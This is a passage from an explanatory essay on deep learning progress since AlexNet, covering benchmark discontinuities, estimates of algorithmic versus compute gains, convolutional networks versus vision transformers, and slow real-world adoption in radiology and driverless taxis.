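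Constantin also found that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had produced a jump in some areas but not others. Speech recognition had a jump in 2011. In question answering, neural networks came into use in 2014 but did not greatly improve on the best methods of 2013. The best program for recognising paraphrases did not use deep learning. Constantin made these judgements from graphs, and they describe the field in early 2017.

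### Do researchers stop once they have the record?

Smooth progress on benchmarks may reflect how researchers work more than the methods they discover. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers often work on a result until it beats the record and then publish it. A large advance then looks like a small one, and the next group builds on the published result.

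Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a change to how networks train. The numbers entering a layer shift as the layers before it learn, so each layer has to keep adjusting. Batch normalisation subtracts each number's average over a small batch of training examples and divides by its spread. The network then learns how far to rescale and shift the results. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a stable range and allows larger changes to the weights at each step.

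*Batch Normalization* (2015) tested its technique on a version of the network that won the 2014 contest. Without the technique, the network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy with a single guess. Adding batch normalisation cut this to 13.3 million, and several other changes, including a learning rate five times as high, cut it further to 2.1 million. Yet the record top-5 error fell only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving the result once they had passed the record.

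The dates weaken this example. *Deep Image* (2015), a paper from another team, places both results in February 2015, so the earlier record, from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), was brand new. Compared with the 2014 winner's 6.66%, the error was 26% lower for that record and 28% lower for batch normalisation. Two groups making similar progress at the same time would also produce a tiny gap, even if neither had held anything back.

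The example does show that a benchmark record can leave out much of an advance. Training a network in a fraction of the steps saves money for anyone who pays for the computers, but top-5 error does not measure training cost.

Greenblatt acknowledges that researchers also take a large lead when they can get one. Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep network could make it worse. In one comparison, a 34-layer network's first guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, against 27.9% for an 18-layer network. The winning team of 2015 added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next layers and add it to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction. Shortcuts cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%, and accuracy kept improving as layers were added, up to 152. Averaging six such networks lowered the record top-5 error from 4.82% to 3.57%.

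Researchers in the yearly contest had another reason not to stop early, because the organisers revealed the results only after the competition closed. A team that had just beaten the previous year's error could not be sure of winning. Greenblatt's argument therefore applies better to papers published between contests, or after the last one, than to the winning entries. It gives little reason to doubt the steady progress from 2012 to 2015.

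Replies to Greenblatt focus on what the argument means for advanced AI. One commenter agrees that incentives add small steps to a curve but sees no reason they would prevent a large jump, including just before AI reaches human level. Another points out that young technologies tend to move in bigger steps than mature ones. The first aeroplane to fly more than a few kilometres was a much bigger change than a new model of airliner is today. On this view, it matters whether AI is already mature. The same commenter expects many people to be working hard for tiny improvements before human-level AI arrives, much as they did on ImageNet.

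Greenblatt answers that researchers may overlook simple, powerful ideas even when many of them are looking. This disagreement is part of a longer debate between the AI researchers Paul Christiano, who expects mostly continuous progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects more abrupt changes. The 2012 contest fits Greenblatt's answer fairly well, but it is weak evidence about crowded fields because only six teams took part.

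### How AlexNet compares with other technologies

The AI Impacts survey gives some idea of how common large jumps are. Its researchers collected about ninety suggested cases from colleagues, social media and people responding to a reward offer. They examined those that looked promising and had usable data, and left about fifty uninvestigated or unfinished.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress in the 38 trends it studied, 39 of which were of a century or more. Many came from trends so short or noisy that a point far from the line was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls these robust. Only 15 events passed this test. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten that were worth at least a century.

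| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
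| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature | 140 |

AlexNet's improvement was far smaller than these. The only other AI trend in the survey, the rating of the best chess program, had no jump equal to ten years of progress either. Two trends are too few to tell whether progress in AI is unusually smooth.

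Some of the jumps came from steady progress that the record did not show. Aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But they could not fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so their speed did not count towards the record. Their speed and range kept improving, and when a plane finally made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

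Something similar probably happened with convolutional networks. They were already winning contests on small images in 2011, but their progress could not show up in the ImageNet record until someone entered a large convolutional network. Grace notes that a forecaster watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles produced. A forecaster watching the earlier image contests would have had a similar, though less precise, warning about AlexNet.

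The survey also suggests that rapid progress is more likely after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some overlap is inevitable, because when progress suddenly speeds up, the next result will often be well ahead of the old trend. AlexNet followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its result came a few years early, and three years of rapid progress followed.

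Jumps were most common in features of a product that were not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. ImageNet entrants were competing on top-5 error, so a jump of a century would have been more surprising there than in the size of ships.

The survey has serious limitations as a guide to how often technologies jump, because the researchers deliberately looked for discontinuities and Grace describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable. She expects further work to change many details but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

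Because the survey measures jumps in years of progress, it can also miss them in a fast-moving field. At the pace of 2012 to 2015, a ten-year discontinuity after the 2015 contest would have required the error to fall from 3.57% to about 0.013% in one year. This would be roughly one mistake in 7,500 photographs, on a test where many pictures show several objects but have only one official label.

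## How much of the gain came from the method, and how much from chips and data?

The ImageNet results show how fast error rates fell, but not why. Record-setting networks often had both a better method and more training compute than the ones they replaced, and later ones also learned from far more photographs.

One way to separate these causes is to change one thing at a time in an old network. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with the 1989 zip code reader from LeCun's group.

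### Re-running the 1989 network

The original digits are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same 16 by 16 pixels. He used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, as in 1989. His copy of the network misread 82 of the test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one after another.

| Network, with each change added to those above | Passes through the training digits | Test errors |
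|---|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW | 23 | 72 |
| Digits shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce. With the modern loss function, the network learned its training digits perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones, a clear case of overfitting. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, also pulls them slightly towards zero. The largest gain came from shifting the digits, which in effect gave the network more examples.

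Some modern ideas made little difference at this size. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the original network gave no substantial gain, although ReLU had greatly sped up training in the AlexNet experiments. Weight normalisation, another way to make training smoother, did not help much either. A tiny vision transformer, a newer kind of network without convolution, did worse than the 1989 design, though the two had about the same number of weights and operations. Karpathy also thought batch normalisation and shortcuts between layers, two of the main advances of 2015, only matter in much larger networks.

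More data also helped. Trained with the 1989 methods on 50,000 digits, about seven times the original number, the network made 54 errors. Adding the modern methods reduced that to 24.

Both improvements required more computing. The extra passes for the modern methods nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have meant almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. With the larger training set, the network went through 50,000 digits 100 times, processing about 30 times as many examples as in the original run. That would have taken the workstation three months.

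By then Karpathy was running out of easy improvements. He concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network, and so a bigger computer, as well as research on how to keep training stable at that size.

Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much computation as training the 1989 network. Karpathy's count of about 64,000 multiplications per image implies roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the 1989 network, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet. The 1989 workstation would have needed some 60,000 years to do that much computation.

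In a follow-up post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy gives most of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and graphics cards programmable, and who built the image search and the Mechanical Turk service that ImageNet relied on. He says Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly". He sees the progress as the result of tens of thousands of small eureka moments rather than a single large one.

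Better chips and more data explain well why AlexNet came in 2012 and not in the 1990s, but they don't explain why it beat that year's runner-up by about ten percentage points. The other teams had the same photographs and could have bought the same gaming cards, so AlexNet's lead came mostly from the choice of method and the skill to make it run.

### Dividing the credit

Karpathy's results also show why it is hard to divide the credit for an improvement among its causes. Modern methods removed 50 errors when the training set was small, but only 30 when it was large. The extra data removed 28 errors with the old methods and only 8 with the modern ones. Both the methods and the data reduce overfitting, so each gets more credit when it is added first.

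Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. Two causes can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Errors removed by methods | Errors removed by data |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 50 | 8 |
| Data first | 30 | 28 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 18 |

The two averages add up to the full improvement of 58 errors. Methods account for 69% of it and data for 31%. This is a fair way to split the gain, but it ignores cost, and the share for data also includes the effect of the much longer training.

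### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Another approach is to hold the result fixed and measure how much less compute later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. Researchers call the fall in this figure over time algorithmic progress.

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI trained their own copy of AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They then trained newer networks from scratch and measured the compute each used to reach that accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

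| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 times |

The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, saved compute by needing far fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet, although it did more than twice as much arithmetic per image. ShuffleNet mainly saved arithmetic on each image by leaving out many of the connections between filters.

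Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to these sparser connections, batch normalisation, shortcuts between layers, automated searches for better designs and a better choice of network size, but they did not measure each one separately. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it failed to learn, so some of these methods may help little without the others.

Chips improved more slowly over the same period. Under Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, they would have become 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so matching AlexNet would have become nearly 500 times cheaper. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* concludes that in areas of AI with high recent investment, better methods had contributed more than gains in hardware efficiency.

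That comparison leaves out spending. The compute in the largest AI training runs rose about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while Moore's law predicts an eightfold rise over six years. Hernandez and Brown attribute the rest to bigger budgets and to running many chips in parallel. Methods did not contribute more than compute when we count the compute researchers actually used.

The figure of 44 also depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if the original team had stopped there, the saving would have been only 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the newer networks reduced the size of their weight adjustments, which often made these networks look two to four times more efficient and hardly affected their final accuracy.

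However, Hernandez and Brown think 44 may be a large underestimate, because their measure starts with AlexNet. It leaves out the compute AlexNet saved compared with scaling up an earlier system to the same accuracy. They believe this saving was significant but did not try to calculate it. For comparison, they suggest that scaling up an early game-playing network to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. The 44-fold fall therefore covers only the years after the 2012 breakthrough and does not measure how much of the breakthrough itself came from its method.

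### Splitting the gain into methods, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu used the published results of more than a hundred image-recognition networks instead of training their own. Their model predicts the share of photographs that a network labels correctly with a single guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(photographs)

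C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. The function σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the two parts, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Compute and photographs are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The year stands in for better methods, which let a network get more out of the same compute and photographs.

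Putting numbers into the equations shows what each cause is worth.

| Change from AlexNet | C | D | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 1.78 | 61% |
| Ten times the photographs | 0.89 | 1.93 | 62% |
| Ten times the compute | 1.24 | 1.78 | 66% |
| Methods of 2017 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 73% |

The model also gives a halving time. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107 to C, and a year of better methods adds 0.159, so methods add as much as a doubling of compute in about two thirds of a year, or eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on random resamples of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's slower estimate of 16 months falls within that interval.

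Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the progress between pairs of networks among three causes, averaging over the six possible orders of the causes. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer version of the network that won the 2015 contest, and ViT-H/14 is a large vision transformer from 2020.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
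| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same photographs, so none of the gain in the first row came from data. Methods mattered most in the early years, and compute and data became more important later, as laboratories trained models on far larger datasets.

These shares are less precise than they look. In the model, any improvement over the years that compute and photographs do not explain counts as a gain from methods. The model also assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are not good enough to test this assumption. The estimate therefore cannot show whether methods advanced steadily or in leaps.

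### Why the chosen threshold matters

In Hernandez and Brown's tests, ResNet-50 needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. That saving looks modest, and two other newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet did. But ResNet-50 went on to a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, while AlexNet levelled off at 79.1%. The compute saving can't be calculated at the higher accuracy because AlexNet never reached it.

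Erdil and Besiroglu show how far this can change an estimate of the halving time.

| Accuracy to reach, with one guess | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The fastest rate is more than ten times the slowest, and nearly all of the difference comes from the last step. This is because the equations put a ceiling on accuracy. Since σ(C) cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed σ(D), which is about 86% for AlexNet's photographs and the methods of 2012. With those photographs and methods, reaching 80% would take about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, reaching 84% would take about 450 million times, and no amount of compute would reach 88%. A small improvement in method therefore appears to save more compute when the accuracy threshold is closer to the old methods' ceiling.

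These are extrapolations far beyond any network that existed in 2012, so the exact numbers mean little. The choice of threshold matters much less when it is well below the ceiling. Hernandez and Brown got a halving time of 17 months with ResNet-50's accuracy as the threshold, almost the same as with AlexNet's. The choice also matters in language modelling, where *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design at 7.9 or 29 times, depending on the threshold.

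### Was convolution itself essential?

AlexNet combined several ideas, and later networks have made it possible to test the central one, convolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, instead of sliding convolutional filters over it. A calculation called attention determines how much information each patch draws from every other patch, depending on what the patches contain. The network has to learn from its training data that neighbouring patches tend to belong together, an assumption that is built into convolution.

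*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the first large comparison, found that vision transformers trained on about 300 million photographs needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same performance.

But the ResNets were an older design. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) updated a ResNet-50 step by step with ideas from vision transformers, leaving out only attention. The newer training procedure alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. That procedure went through the photographs 300 times instead of 90, so the improvement in method also used more than three times as much compute.

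Changes to the design then raised the accuracy to 81.4%, slightly above that of Swin-T, a transformer that uses a similar amount of computation. Enlarging the filters from 3 to 7 pixels across and removing most of the ReLU-like functions between layers each added 0.7 points. Replacing ReLU with the smoother function that transformers use made no difference. About half of the total improvement came from the training procedure, which suggests that some of the gains attributed to attention in earlier comparisons were available to both kinds of network.

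The same held at a much larger scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled photographs. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet after 110,000 core-hours of training on Google's TPU chips. They estimated that vision transformers that scored 90.2% and 90.3% would take 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chips. The comparison may have favoured the convolutional networks, which Google had optimised for these chips. The extra photographs and compute made a much bigger difference than the design, since the best network of the same convolutional family had reached only 86.8% without extra data.

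Recent comparisons mostly agree. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with a transformer of similar size on 816,183 chest X-rays. Both had learned from ordinary photographs by the same method. At the higher of the two main resolutions, the convolutional network matched the transformer or beat it by up to one point on the adult collections for which the paper gives both scores. On children's X-rays, the choice of network made no significant difference.

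*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested how well networks capture the geometry of fingers in photographs of hands. With the same training photographs and labels, a convolutional network explained 40.5% of the variation and a transformer 37.9%. A larger training set raised the convolutional network's score to 45.5%, a gain about twice the difference between the two designs. Networks trained in other ways, such as by matching pictures to captions, scored about 55%. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) also found that the best networks of both kinds performed similarly on images of single cells.

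Transformers do better than convolutional networks on some tasks. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) trained networks of both kinds to imitate the same very large vision transformer. The two kinds were about equally good at naming the main object in a photograph, but at labelling every pixel, the mid-sized transformer scored 51.8 and its convolutional counterpart 46.3. The transformers may have had an advantage because they were learning from another transformer. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) tested both kinds at three sizes on ARC, a set of puzzles about finding the rule that turns one grid of colours into another, and the transformers did better at every size.

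Newer convolutional designs may narrow such gaps by borrowing ideas from attention. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) describes a purely convolutional network built this way that beat recent vision transformers on ImageNet by 0.4 to 0.8 points with less arithmetic. The network's designers had reason to want that result, and the next transformer could erase a lead this small.

Convolution has a clearer advantage when training data are scarce. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) trained networks from scratch to classify images of fish embryos. Seven convolutional networks scored between 88.3% and 89.9%, while a vision transformer scored 84.8%. The best of the seven had about a tenth as many weights as the transformer. Karpathy's miniature transformer also had difficulty with only 7,291 digits to train on.

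AlexNet was built with limited data and compute, so convolution was probably essential to its result, though it is no longer essential for many tasks. Swin-T can learn from the same 1.2 million photographs, but it needs about six times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet and over three times as many passes through the data. On the two gaming cards used in 2012, Swin-T would have taken more than three months to train, compared with five or six days for AlexNet.

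## What did convolutional networks make possible, and how fast did it change work?

AlexNet could name the main object in a photograph, but few jobs consist of doing that. A driver has to notice every pedestrian, and a radiologist may be looking for a tumour a few millimetres across. At the 2012 workshop in Florence, researchers argued about whether the new method would help with harder tasks like these.

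Jitendra Malik, the sceptic who had asked Hinton for results on realistic photographs, helped settle the argument. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), he and three colleagues at Berkeley tested how well AlexNet's success carried over to Pascal VOC, an older contest in which programs had to draw a box around every object from 20 categories. Progress there had been slow since 2010.

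### From labelling photographs to finding objects

Their program, R-CNN, first uses an older method to pick out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object of any kind. It stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through AlexNet, which turns it into 4,096 numbers. A support vector machine for each category scores the region, and the program discards regions that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

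Pascal VOC had too few labelled photographs to train a network of AlexNet's size, so the group first trained the network on ImageNet and then continued training it on regions of Pascal VOC photographs. This second stage, called fine-tuning, added 8 points to the score.

The score is mean average precision. Precision is the share of a program's boxes that are correct. It usually falls as the program accepts less certain boxes to find more of the objects, so the score averages precision over that range and then over all categories.

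| Program, Pascal VOC 2010 | All 20 categories | Dogs | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable part models | 33.4% | 17.8% | 49.7% | 47.7% |
| UVA | 35.1% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 32.9% |
| Regionlets | 39.7% | 35.8% | 54.5% | 43.5% |
| SegDPM | 40.4% | 40.4% | 50.6% | 47.1% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% | 66.6% | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| R-CNN with adjusted boxes | 53.7% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 58.1% |

R-CNN's best score was a third higher than the best earlier program's. The fairest comparison is with UVA, which used the same method to propose regions but described them with hand-designed features. R-CNN beat it by 15 points even before adjusting the boxes. So the 2012 result carried over to object detection, though the gains varied by object. The score for dogs rose by 30 points over the best earlier program, and the score for cars by only 5.5.

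Using a convolutional network did not guarantee a good result. Most of the programs competing with R-CNN on a larger detection task from the 2013 ImageNet challenge also used convolutional networks, but R-CNN scored 31.4% and the next-best program scored 24.3%.

R-CNN was much more accurate, but it was too slow for many practical uses. It took 13 seconds to process a picture on a GPU, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres in that time. In 2015 another convolutional detector, YOLO, processed 45 pictures a second. For systems that had to react to live video, that gain in speed mattered more than R-CNN's gain in accuracy.

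Other tasks followed at different speeds. R-CNN scored 47.9% on segmentation, which requires a program to label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Girshick and colleagues called this result merely competitive with existing methods. Practical uses came later. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists measuring tumours among the jobs that AI systems now do for radiologists.

In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace network cut the error rate on a standard test of matching pairs of face photographs by about 27%, to 2.65%, close to the human rate of about 2.5%. Whether a face recognition system is usable depends on how many faces it has to compare. A system that wrongly matches one pair in a million is accurate enough to unlock a phone, but it would return about ten wrong people in a search of ten million faces.

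Convolutional networks also enabled computers to play the board game Go much better. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, treated the board as a 19-by-19 image. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, while a search program used both to look ahead. The first network predicted experts' moves 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier programs. DeepMind found that small gains in this accuracy made the program play much better. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, which no earlier program could have done. The win depended on search and on millions of games AlphaGo played against itself, as well as on convolution.

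### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans at the same tasks within five years, or ten at most, and those ten years have now passed. He said a radiologist was "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

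Hinton was partly right about accuracy. In 2021 Jeff Dean of Google wrote in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that neural networks were generally as good as eye doctors at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy and could detect lung cancer at least as well as trained radiologists.

A system called IDx-DR passed a stricter test than matching doctors on stored images. In a trial at ordinary clinics, with pass marks fixed in advance, it had to detect more than 85% of patients with diabetic retinopathy and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 91%. In 2018 the US regulator, the FDA, allowed clinics to use it without a doctor reading the images, which was a new capability in the strict sense, though a narrow one.

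Trials in breast screening have also gone well. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a trial with about 106,000 women used AI to mark suspicious areas and pick out the low-risk images that needed only one reader. In results published in 2025, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

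Yet the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Suppose reading takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. That frees 20% of the working day, so a hospital would need as many radiologists as before once its workload grew by a quarter. Demand has been rising as Americans age and more of them have health insurance.

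AI tools don't always save reading time, either. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every finding it flags. If five scans in 1,000 show a cancer, a tool that catches 90% of the cancers but wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans will raise about 50 false alarms for every four or five cancers it finds.

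Payment rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a program working alone missed a tumour.

These figures rule out the collapse that Hinton's advice implied, but they don't show that AI has had no effect. Without it, hospitals might have hired even more radiologists. AI may also affect pay or beginners first. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg warns that pay could change sharply, because employers now pay breast radiologists mainly by how much work they do. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, worries that AI will absorb the routine work on which beginners learn. Jones runs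 training programmes for a hospital system and so has an interest in the issue. But the problem is worth taking seriously because, as Wu argues, people cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI. His forecast was much closer to the truth if read that way. His mistake was to infer how many people a hospital needs from a machine's performance on one task.

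### Driverless cars

Progress in image recognition encouraged similar optimism about driving. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time. In *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020), a Crooked Timber blogger admitted that his own optimistic predictions had failed and blamed the delays mostly on a few fatal crashes, all but one involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

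The crashes were only part of the problem. Besides recognising objects, a driverless car has to measure distances, predict what other road users will do, choose a path and control the steering and brakes. A good average score is not enough, because small chances of error add up over a long drive. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, three years before AlexNet, and later became a separate company under the same parent. Its cars use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. It did not open a service without drivers to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix.

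Waymo's service had reached 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo does not publish detailed fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates for each city, listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars.

California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

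| Waymo in California, 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Rides in September | 1.53 million, up 50% in a year |
| Rides from July to September | 4.08 million, down 3% on the previous quarter |
| Miles driven from July to September | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles without a passenger | 47.9%, up from 41.1% |
| Stops for help from remote staff | About 4 per 100 rides |
| Collisions of any kind, however minor | 6.0 per million miles |

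The summer dip coincided with a pause in motorway driving that lasted more than two months. Hubbard suggests that the empty miles may come from a fleet growing faster than demand, or from driving to prepare for new areas, but the data are not enough to confirm either explanation.

Waymo crossed the capability threshold with a combination of software and remote staff. A car needs the staff's help about once every 200 miles. If every such stop ended the trip, few people would pay for the service, but a remote worker can usually limit the stop to a short delay.

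The cars also seem safe. Over more than 220 million miles, they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injuries than human drivers, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Public trust has lagged behind this safety record.

Driverless taxis are a new capability with a small economic effect so far. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, and Waymo's current rate amounts to about 0.04% of that. The effect may already be larger among people who drive for a living. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the decline Waymo caused.

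### Why adoption can lag behind methods

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that such delays are typical. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because methods, applications and adoption each move at a different speed. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, which fit driverless cars as well as his own example of language models.

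| Stage | Language models | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Networks that detect cars and people |
| Products | A code editor with AI | A car with sensors, maps and remote help |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Taxi passengers in 14 cities |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Households giving up their own cars |

When factories adopted electricity, the last stage was slow. Many owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor in each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Better motors alone could not have brought those gains much sooner.

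On this view, a better AI model does not remove outside obstacles such as Medicare's payment rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow economic effects even if AI continues to improve quickly. Their argument is about useful work and does not rule out sudden harm. In a May 2026 post on their website, they note that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

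They also distinguish between releasing a capability and people using it. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. This weakens the example, because the low use was a product problem that a single update largely fixed.

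Language models may also spread faster than earlier technologies because they need less adaptation to each task. A convolutional network that finds tumours needs thousands of labelled scans, approval from a regulator and a connection to the hospital's systems, and none of that work carries over to a task such as checking invoices. Fine-tuning reduced the number of examples needed for each new task, but each task still needed some. A single language model can summarise a contract, draft a letter or write code from instructions in ordinary words.

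US surveys support this reply. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text or images, by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. It spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that adoption was fast because people already had computers and internet access.

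The lead is smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used generative AI after two years, compared with 25% for the personal computer after three. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster, but they say it feels much faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. User counts also don't show how little many people use the technology. In late 2024, generative AI assisted with only 1% to 7% of all working hours.

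### Use at work, profits and economic growth

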